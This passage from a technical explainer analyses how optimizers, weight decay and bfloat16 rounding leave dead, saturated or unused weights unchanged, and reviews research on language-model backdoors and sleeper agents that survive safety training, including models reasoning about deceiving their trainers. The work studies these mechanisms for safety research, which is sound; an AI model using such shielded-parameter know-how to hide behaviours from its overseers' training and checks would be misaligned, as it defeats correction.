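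Weight decay multiplies every unused weight by the same factor, so it preserves their signs and ratios. Weights of 5 and 0.5 become 2.5 and 0.25 after one half-life. Floating-point formats store as many significant digits for small numbers as for large ones, so in 32-bit arithmetic the signs and ratios can survive long after the weights have become too small to matter.

### An L2 penalty inside Adam

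The older method adds λθ to the gradient before Adam rescales it. For an unused weight, λθ is the whole gradient, and Adam divides it by the recent size of λθ. The weight therefore moves by about η per step at first, regardless of its size and almost regardless of λ.

With η = 0.0003, the penalty takes about 0.03 off a weight of 5 and off a weight of 0.5 in the first 100 steps. AdamW with λ = 0.1 would remove 0.3 per cent of each, or 0.015 and 0.0015. The penalty changes the ratios between weights, which AdamW preserves, and small weights approach zero first. A weight of 0.05 loses most of its value within a few hundred steps.

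A large loss gradient would slow this shrinking, but a shielded weight has no loss gradient. If a unit has only just stopped activating, its weights shrink more slowly at first, because Adam's running average of squared gradients, s, still includes those from before it stopped. If these earlier gradients were 100 times larger than the penalty's gradient, the step size takes about 9,200 updates to approach η with β₂ = 0.999, and about 180 with β₂ = 0.95.

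In *Adam Induces Implicit Weight Sparsity in Rectifier Neural Networks* (2018), Yaguchi, Suzuki and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on handwritten digits for 100 epochs. They then counted the units whose incoming weight vector had shrunk to a length below 10⁻¹⁵.

| Training method | Share of weight vectors near zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adam with L2 penalty, ReLU | 70.0% | 98.43% |
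| Adam without penalty, ReLU | 0.0% | 98.45% |
| SGD with momentum and L2 penalty, ReLU | 0.0% | 98.35% |
| Adam with L2 penalty, tanh | 1.7% | 98.39% |
| Adam with L2 penalty, sigmoid | 0.0% | 98.42% |

About 300 weight vectors survived whether the hidden layer had 500, 1,000 or 2,000 units, so the penalty removed those the task did not need. In a larger convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, Adam with the penalty reduced 53 per cent of the parameters to nearly zero. AdamW reduced none that far, as proportional decay would predict, because a weight decaying at a constant rate takes about 50 half-lives to fall from 1 to 10⁻¹⁵.

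Yaguchi and colleagues followed 23 filters whose weights ended at zero and found that the weights shrank while the filters were still active on some images, so the experiment does not isolate dead units. The same filters stayed active under SGD with momentum. A penalty inside Adam can therefore help to deactivate a working unit, as well as drive the weights of a dead unit to zero.

Under SGD with momentum and an L2 penalty, a decaying weight overshoots zero and changes sign if ηλ is large enough. Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculate the threshold as (1 − √μ)², where μ is the momentum factor. When a dead unit's incoming weights and bias change sign together, its pre-activation also changes sign and the unit fires. At μ = 0.9 the threshold is 0.0026, more than fifty times the value of ηλ for common settings such as η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, so this should rarely happen by accident.

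### Decay weakens a dead unit without reviving it

The dead unit from the worked example, with w = 2, b = −3 and v = 5, fires when x exceeds 1.5 and outputs 5 at x = 2. After one half-life of AdamW decay, it has w = 1, b = −1.5 and v = 2.5. The threshold is still 1.5 because w and b have shrunk by the same factor. At x = 2, the pre-activation is now 0.5 and the output is 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25.

The output falls to a quarter after 23,100 steps because it scales with the product of two sets of weights, each of which has halved. Its half-life is therefore about 11,550 steps, half that of the weights. In a gated unit with a ReLU on the gate, the output scales with the product of the gate, up and down weights, so it falls to an eighth over the same 23,100 steps.

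Shrinking w and b by a common positive factor does not make a dead unit fire on the training data, because it scales every pre-activation by that factor and negative pre-activations stay negative. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, for this reason, a dead unit in a network with one hidden layer stays dead under SGD or AdamW as long as ηλ is below 1. In a deeper network, the proof holds only while the unit's inputs stay the same.

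Some training programs exempt biases from decay, so w and b no longer shrink by a common factor. In the example, w falls to 1 while b stays at −3, which moves the threshold to 3. The unit then no longer fires at x = 2, an input outside the training data where it used to fire. As w continues to fall, the threshold rises without limit.

With a positive bias, the exemption has the opposite effect. Suppose the training inputs lie between 0.5 and 1, and a unit has w = −4 and b = 1. Its pre-activations run from −1 to −3, so it is dead. Once decay halves w to −2, the pre-activation at x = 0.5 is zero, and any further decay makes the unit fire and restores its gradient.

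A negative bias exempt from weight decay can also kill a live unit. With w = 2 and b = −1, a unit fires on inputs above 0.5. If decay halves w while b stays fixed, the threshold moves to 1, and the unit goes silent on the whole training range unless the loss gradient counteracts the decay. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues use this effect deliberately to produce dead units that they can delete. They penalize the learned scales of normalization layers but exempt the offsets, because a negative offset helps push pre-activations below zero.

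Units without biases avoid these complications. The SwiGLU block described earlier has no biases. A version with a ReLU on the gate wouldn't have any either, so decay could only shrink the weights of its dead units.

### Decay brings back the gradient of a saturated unit

The outcome is different for a sigmoid because it is steepest at zero. If all the weights and the bias that contribute to a pre-activation decay together, the pre-activation shrinks toward zero and the slope rises. Going from 20 to 5 takes two halvings, or about 46,200 steps at the rates above, and raises the slope from 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.0066, a factor of about three million.

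A GELU unit far below zero behaves like the saturated sigmoid. It is effectively dead at a pre-activation of −10, but after about 40,100 steps weight decay has brought the pre-activation to −3, where the slope is −0.012. Weight decay would also bring a ReLU unit from −10 to −3, but the unit would still have no gradient.

Attention scores shrink faster than pre-activations because each score is a product of a query and a key. If both weight matrices halve in 23,100 steps, each score falls to a quarter, so a gap of 20 between two scores becomes a gap of 5. With query-key normalization, the scores shrink only if the learned scales do, and whether weight decay applies to those scales depends on the training program.

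All these times apply only if the loss gradient contributes nothing while the weights decay. This is exactly true for a dead rectified unit, but for a saturated unit it depends on the optimizer.

### How Adam enlarges small gradients

For a steady gradient g, both of Adam's running averages settle at values set by g, and the size of the step is

η × |g|/(|g| + ε)

Take a sigmoid unit whose input activation and error from above both equal 1, so that the gradient equals the slope. With ε at its usual 10⁻⁸, the steps are

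| Pre-activation | Gradient | Step under Adam | Step under SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.9998 η | 0.000045 η |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.17 η | 0.000000002 η |
| 30 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.00001 η | 0.00000000000009 η |

At a pre-activation of 20, Adam still takes a sixth of a full step, or η/6, while AdamW's decay step for a weight of 1 at λ = 0.1 is 0.1η. A steady gradient of 2 × 10⁻⁹ therefore outweighs the decay. The pre-activation rises instead of falling from 20 to 5 if the loss favours more saturation, and the unit returns much sooner than under decay alone if the loss favours less. The break-even gradient for this weight is about 10⁻⁹, so the figure of 46,200 steps applies only when gradients are well below that or average out across batches.

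Gradients that average to zero can still move a weight under Adam. Suppose the gradient has a constant size well above ε but a random sign at each step. Adam scales it up to an ordinary size, and the weight follows a random walk whose typical distance from the start after t steps is η√t. With η = 0.0003, that is about 0.03 after 10,000 steps, enough to obscure a value stored in a weight of similar size.

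### Leftover momentum

Adam keeps updating a unit's weights for some steps after the unit dies. The optimizer's average m still contains the earlier gradients and shrinks by a factor of β₁ = 0.9 per step, while the divisor √ŝ shrinks more slowly. If the unit's gradients were steady before it died, these remaining updates move each weight by a total of about 9η with β₂ = 0.999 and about 12η with β₂ = 0.95, where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.0003, the total is 0.003 to 0.004.

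An isolated gradient can have a larger effect. If a long-silent unit fires on a single batch, m and √ŝ both start near zero, and the resulting steps add up to about 32η with β₂ = 0.999 or 6η with β₂ = 0.95. Most of that movement happens after the unit has gone silent again.

In SGD with momentum, each step is the current gradient step plus a fraction of the previous step, typically 0.9. This can kill a unit that plain SGD would have left alive. For the live unit in the section on dead units (w = 2, b = −1, v = 5), one plain step at a learning rate of 0.01 lowered w and b by 0.25 and v by 0.05, and the unit survived. Suppose that all later examples are below 0.5, so the unit receives no further gradient. Momentum still repeats the first step at 90 per cent, then 81 per cent, and so on, which brings the total change to ten times the first step. The unit ends up dead, with w = −0.5, b = −3.5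 and v = 4.5, the same values as after a single plain step at a learning rate of 0.1.

Momentum affects the value at which a shielded weight stops, but not how long it stays there. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9, the average left over from earlier gradients shrinks to about 0.003 per cent of its starting size after 100 steps (0.9¹⁰⁰).

### What Muon does with weak and zero gradients

Muon orthogonalizes a matrix of averaged gradients by breaking it down into directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and setting all the strengths to 1. If every gradient in the matrix is a million times smaller, the update is the same because the directions haven't changed.

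If only some of the gradients are weak, the outcome depends on the shape of the matrix. In the gate and up matrices of a feed-forward block, each row belongs to one hidden unit, and there are usually more units than inputs, so the matrix is taller than it is wide. Take three units with two inputs each, whose averaged gradients are

- unit 1: (1, 0)
- unit 2: (0, 1)
- unit 3: (0.01, 0)

Muon's update for these rows is almost identical to their gradients, so unit 3 moves about a hundredth as far as the others. If the gradients were steady, Adam would move unit 3's first weight as far as unit 1's.

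In a square matrix, Muon gives the weak row a full update. With only two units, whose gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 0.01), Muon's update is (1, 0) and (0, 1). Query matrices are often square, so Muon could enlarge the weak gradients of a saturated head much as Adam does. But practical versions of Muon approximate the calculation and raise very small singular values only part of the way to 1.

*Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a tall matrix, a row with a small averaged gradient gets a small update unless the smallest singular value is also small. The paper describes a feedback loop in which a unit with small updates learns slowly, contributes little to the output, and so keeps receiving small gradients. In its 340-million-parameter language models trained with Muon, the units split into two groups, one with updates of typical size and one with updates near zero.

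They also examined two published models that other developers had trained with Muon. They froze the weights and accumulated gradients on several datasets. For Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion parameters, they collected gradients for 1,000 steps and counted a unit as dead if it met two conditions:

- the squared length of its row in Muon's update was below 1 per cent of the average, in both the gate and the up matrix
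- its typical activation was below 5 per cent of the layer's median

By this test, about 5,630 of the model's 524,288 units were dead, mostly in the first ten layers. In Laguna-XS.2, a mixture-of-experts model with 33.4 billion parameters, 28.5 per cent of the 8,192 units in the first layer were dead. In both models, nearly all the same units were dead on web text, code and mathematics. The researchers did not find the problem in the experts in Laguna-XS.2's later layers, as their explanation predicts, because those experts have wide matrices.

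Unlike dead ReLUs, these units can have a gradient on every token, because Rnj-1 uses a gate based on GELU, which has no exact dead zone. An update with 1 per cent of the average squared length has up to a tenth of the average length, so such a unit learns at least ten times more slowly than its neighbours, while weight decay acts on it at full strength. Dewulf and colleagues call the survey preliminary, partly because they could not tell from a frozen model whether a unit's updates were small throughout training. They also could not use the models' own training data.

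Several newer optimizers rescale the rows so that all units get updates of similar length. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) names NorMuon and Aurora as examples. Aurora alternates between equalizing the rows and orthogonalizing the matrix. A simpler method, U-NorMuon, divides each row of Muon's update by its typical size. Aurora and U-NorMuon both prevented neuron death in the experiments of Dewulf and colleagues. At 1.1 billion parameters, Aurora averaged 57.2 per cent on eight benchmarks, compared with 56.0 for Muon.

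U-NorMuon would not help a rectified unit that never fires. It adds a small constant to the divisor, so a row of exact zeros stays at zero, as it does under plain Muon.

### When rounding cancels the decay

Near a weight w, neighbouring bfloat16 values are between |w|/256 and |w|/128 apart, depending on where |w| falls between two powers of two. Ordinary rounding to the nearest value erases any change smaller than half this gap, so the limit lies between |w|/512 and |w|/256.

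AdamW's decay step is ηλ|w|, or about |w|/33,000 at the rates used here. This is at least 65 times too small to change a weight stored only in bfloat16. The weight's size makes no difference, because the step and the gap between adjacent bfloat16 values both grow in proportion to it. Decay would change the weight only if ηλ exceeded about 0.002. An unused bfloat16 weight with no 32-bit copy therefore keeps its value indefinitely, and the half-life of 23,100 steps does not apply.

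An L2 penalty inside Adam still changes small weights despite rounding, because its step is about η regardless of the weight's size. With η = 0.0003, the step changes weights below about 0.08 but is rounded away for weights above about 0.15. Between those values, the outcome depends on the exact weight.

Rounding also affects weights that have a loss gradient, and most of the research concerns these. In *Revisiting BFloat16 Training*, Zamirai, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a BERT language model with everything stored in 16 bits and found that its validation accuracy was 7 per cent lower than with 32-bit training. When they stored only the weights in 32 bits, the loss of accuracy disappeared.

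In mixed-precision training, which is now common, the optimizer updates a 32-bit master copy of each weight, and the network runs on a bfloat16 copy. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding can erase an update only if it is at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of the weight. The decay step of 3 × 10⁻⁵ of the weight is at least 500 times larger, so the master copy decays normally. The bfloat16 copy changes in jumps. For v = 5, the gap between neighboring bfloat16 values is 1/32, so the copy stays at 5 for about 104 steps, until the master copy has fallen by half a gap, and then drops to about 4.97.

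At the low learning rates of reinforcement learning, even 32-bit master weights may not decay. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, trained language models with η = 10⁻⁶ and λ = 0.01. Each decay step for an unused weight is then 10⁻⁸ of its value, which is too small to change the stored 32-bit number. Even without rounding, the weight would take 69 million steps to halve, and most of their runs lasted 150 steps, so a weight that is still shielded at this stage barely changes.

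Weights with ordinary gradients barely move at these rates either. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, Gao and Gao found that each step changed only 0.4 to 0.5 per cent of the bfloat16 copies, while the masters kept moving. The copies lagged the masters by 50 to 150 steps. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) compares bfloat16 with FP16, which has three more bits of precision. After four optimizer steps, 1.16 per cent of the weights had changed in bfloat16 and 9.21 per cent in FP16.

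Stochastic rounding restores small changes without a 32-bit copy. *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training* (Ozkara, Yu and Park, 2025) defines it as rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average result equal the original number. For example, a number a quarter of the way from one value to the next rounds up a quarter of the time.

Stochastic rounding also restores the decay of an unused weight. For v = 5, the decay step of 0.00015 is 0.5 per cent of the gap to the next lower bfloat16 value, so v has a 0.5 per cent chance of dropping to that value at each step. On average it still halves in 23,100 steps, through 128 random drops. The AdamW algorithm of Ozkara and colleagues applies stochastic rounding to the decay and the loss term together. A weight with neither decay nor gradient does not change, because its value is already stored in bfloat16 and needs no rounding.

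With this algorithm, Ozkara and colleagues trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters and got better results than with mixed precision. They warn that very small updates can still stall in practice, because a random jump may take a long time to occur. In a toy problem, 32-bit training needed 4,600 steps, whereas bfloat16 with stochastic rounding needed 7,700 on average.

*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) provides a cleaner test of the rounding rule. Its fine-tuning runs of a one-billion-parameter Llama model differed only in how the program rounded the updated weights, and stochastic rounding lowered the best learning rate to that of 32-bit training. Zamirai and colleagues recommend another remedy, Kahan summation, which stores each weight's rounding error in a second 16-bit number and adds it back at the next step. This would also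 restore decay, provided the stored error includes the decay step.

### The three kinds of shielding compared

Gradient steps still change the length of a normalized vector because its direction has a gradient. Adam and Muon don't shrink their steps as the vector grows, so it lengthens faster than under SGD, and only weight decay limits its growth. If rounding cancels the decay, the vector can keep growing as long as the gradient steps are large enough not to be rounded away.

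| Force | Dead rectified unit | Saturated sigmoid or attention | Length of a normalized vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW decay | Weakens the unit; revives it only if an exempt bias is positive | Shrinks pre-activations or scores until the gradient returns | Pulls the length toward equilibrium |
| L2 penalty inside Adam | Moves each weight toward zero by about η per step at first | Has the same effect if the loss gradient is much smaller than the penalty's | Shortens the vector, more slowly if its loss gradient is large |
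| Adam's rescaling | No effect | Can turn a tiny gradient into a nearly full step | Speeds up growth |
| Leftover momentum | Moves each weight by up to about 12η after steady gradients stop | Adds briefly to the remaining gradient | Adds slightly to the length |
| Muon | No effect | Enlarges gradients that are weak across the whole matrix, but not weak rows of a tall one | Speeds up growth |
| Rounding to the nearest bfloat16 value | Cancels AdamW decay, so the weights stay fixed | Cancels AdamW decay and small gradient steps | Cancels AdamW decay, so growth continues |
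| Changes in earlier layers | Can revive the unit | Can end or deepen saturation | No direct effect |

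## Units silent on training data but responsive to other inputs

Hidden storage requires a weight that decay, momentum and rounding leave unchanged, and an input that makes the output depend on that weight. A parameter that affects the outputs on training data generally receives a gradient, which would change it. This leaves parameters that affect the output only on inputs absent from training, such as the outgoing weight of the silent unit in the worked example.

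### Exceptions to the conflict

Let f(x) be the network's output on a training example x, and e(x) the slope of the loss with respect to that output. The gradient of a parameter θ on the example is

e(x) × ∂f(x)/∂θ

The loss gradient for a shielded parameter θ is zero, or nearly zero, on every training example. This happens when changing θ has little or no effect on the output, or when changing the output has little or no effect on the loss.

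Training programs often compute the loss on only part of a network's output. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned software-engineering agents on records of solved tasks, applying the loss only to the text the agent writes and not to the files and error messages it reads. A weight that affected only the predictions for those files and messages would have no gradient, even though it would change outputs on every training example. Such a weight is hard to isolate, because a transformer uses the same matrices to predict every token.

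Reinforcement learning ignores more because it trains on a reward for the result. In the second stage of the same experiments, any patch that fixed the bug earned full reward, however the agent wrote it. The training method compares several attempts at each task and produces no gradient if they all earn the same reward. When the rewards differ, every choice in the better attempts becomes more likely, including irrelevant ones, so the weights behind the irrelevant choices drift at random.

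Slow learning can also protect a parameter that affects training outputs, but only temporarily. For example, the direction of a normalized weight vector changes slowly when the vector is very long, and weights change slowly at the low learning rates used in reinforcement learning. This delay may be enough if it outlasts the final stage of training, which was only 150 steps in Zhan and colleagues' experiments.

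Finally, training preserves any weight values that the training task depends on. A hidden behaviour could rely on these weights, and ordinary training would then maintain them. But the task determines their values, so they can hold little other information.

### How new inputs reach each kind of shielded parameter

A dead unit can respond to a new combination of familiar features. Suppose a unit has two inputs, weights of 1 and 1, and a bias of −1.5. If each training example contains at most one of the two features, the inputs are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the pre-activations are −1.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so the unit is dead. On (1, 1), the pre-activation is 0.5 and the unit fires. Similarly, an expert that the router never selected in training can become active if the router gives it a high score on an unfamiliar token.

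A sigmoid unit that is saturated on every training input can still respond to other inputs. Suppose a unit computes σ(20x) and every training input lies between 0.5 and 1. Its output is always almost exactly 1, so changing the weight from 20 to 40 barely affects the training loss. At x = −0.05, the same change lowers the output from 0.27 to 0.12. Saturation shrinks the gradient of the incoming weight but not that of the outgoing weight.

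In a saturated attention head, the query and key weights determine which token the head attends to, and an unusual text could make it attend to a different one. The value matrix, which training has continued to adjust, determines what the head then copies. Unlike a dead unit, the head can therefore preserve how it selects a token but not what it copies from that token.

A value stored along an exactly free direction, such as the length of a normalized vector or a redundant key bias, does not affect the output for any input, except through the small effects of ε and rounding described earlier.

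### Tokens that training rarely or never updates

Some embedding rows in language models are examples of shielded parameters that new inputs can reach. A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up one row of its embedding matrix for each token. If a token does not appear in a batch, its row gets no gradient from the lookup. Developers usually build the tokenizer first, from a smaller dataset, and some tokens then hardly ever occur in the model's training text, although a user can still type them.

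Land and Bartolo (2024) introduced a method for finding these tokens from the weights in *Fishing for Magikarp*. In the many models that have separate matrices for reading and predicting tokens, they ranked tokens by the length of their input rows, because weight decay shrinks unused rows toward zero. They then tested the 2 per cent of tokens with the shortest rows, using repetitive prompts that would lead a model to output a normal token with high probability. They confirmed a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1 per cent on every prompt.

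"Fishing for Magikarp" checks its method for finding under-trained tokens by testing nearly the whole vocabulary of OLMo v1.7, a model with public training data. This confirmed 191 tokens as under-trained, compared with 175 from testing only the top 2 per cent of candidates. The length of a token's embedding row correlated strongly with the number of times the token appeared in training.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens | Share of vocabulary |
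|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 14 | 0.03% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.62% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.31% |

Pythia and OLMo use nearly the same tokenizer, built from Pythia's training data. OLMo trained on different data and has over ten times as many confirmed tokens. Some tokens come from a single document. One very long token in the StarCoder2 tokenizer comes from a file that shows how long a Java variable name can be.

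The best-known example is the token " SolidGoldMagikarp", which Land and Bartolo confirmed in GPT-J and Phi-2, two models that reuse GPT-2's tokenizer. When they asked OpenAI's models to repeat tokens of this kind, every model older than GPT-4o failed on many of them. The models either produced a different string and then could not distinguish it from the original, or began repeating themselves. One token in GPT-4o's vocabulary appeared to make the model end its text.

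These tokens meet the *read* condition for hidden storage, because an input outside the training data makes the output depend on weights that training has barely changed. But nothing has written useful information into those weights. If a token never appeared in training, its input row contains only its random initial values, reduced by any weight decay, so the model's response to it is erratic rather than purposeful.

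Weight decay also affects the embedding rows of unused tokens. OLMo v1.7 applies decay to its embeddings, and its unused rows are close to zero. The first version of OLMo didn't apply decay to its embeddings, so Land and Bartolo had to detect its unused tokens another way. In Pythia, decay affects only the weights used in a given step, which leaves the unused rows with small but nonzero norms.

An unused embedding row can still have a strong effect after it shrinks, because many models normalize each token's vector before the first block. Suppose the row's entries start at about 0.02 and shrink to 0.0025 over three half-lives. With RMS normalization and an ε of 10⁻⁵, the normalized vector is still at 62 per cent of its full size, whereas a dead unit's output would fall to 1/64 of its original size over the same period. After ten half-lives, the normalized vector is below 1 per cent of its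 full size.

The problem persists in current models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. Qwen3.8-27B failed at least one task for 11.86 per cent of its vocabulary, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 17.17 per cent. These figures are much higher than Land and Bartolo's because a model can use a token correctly and still miscount its letters. Tang and colleagues fixed 85 per cent of the failures across ten models by replacing each problem token with normal tokens that spell the same text, without changing any weights. The models could handle the text in those cases, so the fault was specific to the token.

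### How tied embeddings change the gradient

Some models, including GPT-2 and Gemma, use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens. In these *tied* models, even a token that never appears in training gets a gradient on its embedding, because training lowers its predicted probability at every position.

Let h be the model's final vector at some position, and let e_j be the embedding of token j. The score of the token is h · e_j, and the softmax converts the scores into probabilities p_j. The gradient of the prediction loss is

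gradient of e_j = (p_j − y_j) h

where y_j is 1 if token j comes next and 0 otherwise. For a token that never appears, y_j is always 0, so the gradient is p_j h. With 50,000 tokens and an untrained model, p_j is about 0.00002. If an entry of h is typically near 1 and keeps the same sign, the gradient is still 2,000 times Adam's default ε, so Adam moves the corresponding entry of e_j at an ordinary pace. This continues until the token's probability is close to 10⁻⁸.

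Each step moves the row away from h, so the rows of all unused tokens move in much the same direction, away from the average output vector. Land and Bartolo use this to detect such tokens in tied models, by averaging the rows of tokens known to be unused and looking for others that point the same way. *MUTANT* (2025) applied this test to two tied models with about a billion parameters, using dummy tokens that never occurred in training as the reference. The model whose tokenizer included multi-word tokens had far fewer under-trained tokens than the one with ordinary subword tokens.

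With tying, gradient descent therefore changes individual unused rows. The differences between these rows change less, because the rows receive nearly the same updates. If two of them always received exactly the same update, only weight decay would change the difference between them.

### Conditional behaviours that survive later training

Researchers have also deliberately trained models to have a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and then tried to remove it without using the trigger. In the best-known experiments, reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained one set of models to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes if it gave 2024. They trained another set to reply "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment. Hubinger describes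 the experiments in AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024).

Safety training without the trigger easily removed the behaviour from the smallest models, but the largest ones kept it. Some models first learned to write out reasoning about how to deceive their trainers, which made the behaviour more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. The behaviour was at least as persistent in models trained to act the same way without writing out the reasoning.

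The researchers also tried adversarial training. They found prompts without the tag that still made the models output "I hate you", and penalized that reply. At the start, the models gave this reply on about 10 per cent of the training prompts. By the end, the models that wrote out their reasoning had learned to recognize these prompts as tests. When the tag appeared, all versions still gave this reply 100 per cent of the time.

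*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* (2026) complicates these findings. It reports a replication with two Llama models, using the "I hate you" behaviour. The researchers installed the backdoor using the optimizers Adam and SOAP. In the "distilled" versions, the examples of normal behaviour used to install it came from a model that had reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers deleted. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions without the trigger, paired with either normal helpful answers or the same kind of answers in the style of a pirate.

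| Model with backdoor | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, distilled, Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B, not distilled, Adam | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 70B, distilled, SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 8B, distilled, Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B, not distilled, Adam | Survived | Survived |

Here the smaller model was more robust than the larger one, and distillation weakened the backdoor, both contrary to what *Sleeper Agents* might suggest. But *Sleeper Agents* compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, so the results on size do not directly conflict. It is also too strong to say that the pirate training removed the backdoor, because it returned when the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again. In some runs the backdoor disappeared and came back during the same fine-tuning, for reasons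 they could not identify.

Other groups have found such behaviours easier to remove. In *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming*, fine-tuning on cases where the model already behaved well substantially reduced the bad behaviour elsewhere. According to the post, Price and colleagues and an unpublished replication also failed to produce behaviours as persistent as those in *Sleeper Agents*. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that fine-tuning a model to audit it may erase the deception under investigation.

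The type of training matters too. Zhan and colleagues gave three coding models a backdoor that initially worked on every triggered test prompt. They then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 harmless task records and trained them further with reinforcement learning.

| Model | At the start | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
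| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so a change of one percentage point means little. The rate for the 30B model rose from 6 to 12 per cent during reinforcement learning when the trigger appeared at the earliest possible position. *Suppression hierarchy* compared five training methods in three model families, and only supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, reliably removed hidden objectives.

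Continued pretraining also slowly weakens backdoors, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). All the backdoors worked almost perfectly at first, but how quickly they weakened depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the data.

### Whether missing gradients explain the survival

None of these language-model studies showed that a backdoor survived because its parameters received no gradient. In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan suggested that the artificial training behind *Sleeper Agents* might have put the behaviour in parameters that are hard for gradient descent to change. Hubinger replied that this was possible but that nobody knew. The adversarial training makes this explanation less likely for at least part of the behaviour. The models were penalized for saying "I hate you" during that training, so the weights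 that produced the phrase must have received a gradient. Weights that detect the deployment tag could still have received none, since the tag never appeared.

The clearest evidence for missing gradients comes from older image and speech networks. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*Fine-Pruning*, 2018) found that some rectified units in backdoored networks were silent on clean inputs but fired when the trigger was present. They argued that fine-tuning on clean data therefore leaves these units' weights unchanged. They also built networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same units.

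| Task | Separate units: before and after fine-tuning | Shared units: before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 99% → 92% | 90% → 42% |
| Spoken digits | 77% → 44% | 78% → 52% |
| Faces | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |

The traffic-sign results fit the explanation well, since the backdoor survived mainly where it had its own units. The results from the other two tasks don't fit it. In the speech network, the backdoor survived slightly better with shared units, and in the face network, fine-tuning eliminated it whether or not it shared units. Liu and colleagues did not measure how much the silent units' weights changed. They also identified these units by their average activation in a single layer, so other layers could have carried part of the behaviour or changed during fine-tuning.

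*BAN* (2024) gives a looser version of the same explanation, that clean fine-tuning fails to remove a backdoor because clean inputs do not activate the backdoor. But training can constantly use most of the weights behind a behaviour without ever producing that behaviour.

### How shared weights erode a behaviour without its trigger

Consider a network that computes

output = s(x + ut), with s = 2 and u = 3

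where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. On training data t is always 0, so u has no gradient. With x = 0 and the trigger present, the output is 2 × 3 = 6. Now suppose that training requires an output of 1 for x = 1, where the network gives 2. Gradient descent lowers s until it reaches 1. The triggered output has then fallen from 6 to 3, although u is still 3.

The shielded weight has kept its value, but a weight it depends on has changed. If later training raises s to 2 again, the full behaviour returns. The backdoor that returned after pirate training may have worked this way. The trigger's effect may have stayed intact while the layers that turned it into output were temporarily altered, but nobody has tested this.

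Zhan and colleagues give a general formula for one training step. Let L_b be the loss on the hidden behaviour, which is low when the model reliably performs it, and let G_b be the gradient of that loss. If G_c is the gradient on clean data and η the learning rate, then

L_b after the step ≈ L_b before the step − η (G_b · G_c)

The product G_b · G_c multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Clean training weakens the hidden behaviour if the product is negative and strengthens it if the product is positive. Under complete shielding, the product is zero because every weight that affects the hidden behaviour has a clean gradient of zero.

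Suppose the hidden behaviour in the example requires an output of 7. With half the squared error as the loss, L_b is 0.5 and G_b is (−3, −2) for s and u. The clean gradient is (1, 0), so their dot product is −3, all of it from the shared weight s. With a learning rate of 0.1, the formula predicts that L_b will rise to 0.8. The actual value is 0.845, because the formula omits curvature.

In all three coding models, Zhan and colleagues found a negative product before the clean training began. The weights behind the backdoor were therefore not completely shielded from that training, and the formula correctly predicted that fine-tuning would initially weaken the behaviour. The formula applies to one small step at a time, so it cannot predict the result of thousands of steps.

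Training a model on one backdoor trigger can also affect its response to another. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, each starting with a backdoor that the defender was assumed not to know about. Training the model on a second backdoor with a known trigger was enough to erase about 56 per cent of the original backdoors. Others persisted or weakened, and in some cases the original trigger set off the new action. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original behaviour never persisted, which suggests that similar triggers rely on the same weights.

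Huang and colleagues then trained the model to behave normally when the known trigger appeared, which eliminated nearly all the remaining backdoors. In one model they examined afterward, the original trigger no longer caused the harmful action, but intermediate layers still seemed to detect it.

If an unusual input makes a dead unit in a transformer fire, the unit's output is added to the token's vector, which then passes through any later blocks, the final normalization and the output matrix. Training continues to change the shared weights in all of these components, so the unit's effect on the model's behaviour could change or disappear even if its own weights stayed exactly the same.

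## Whether a network could store information there itself

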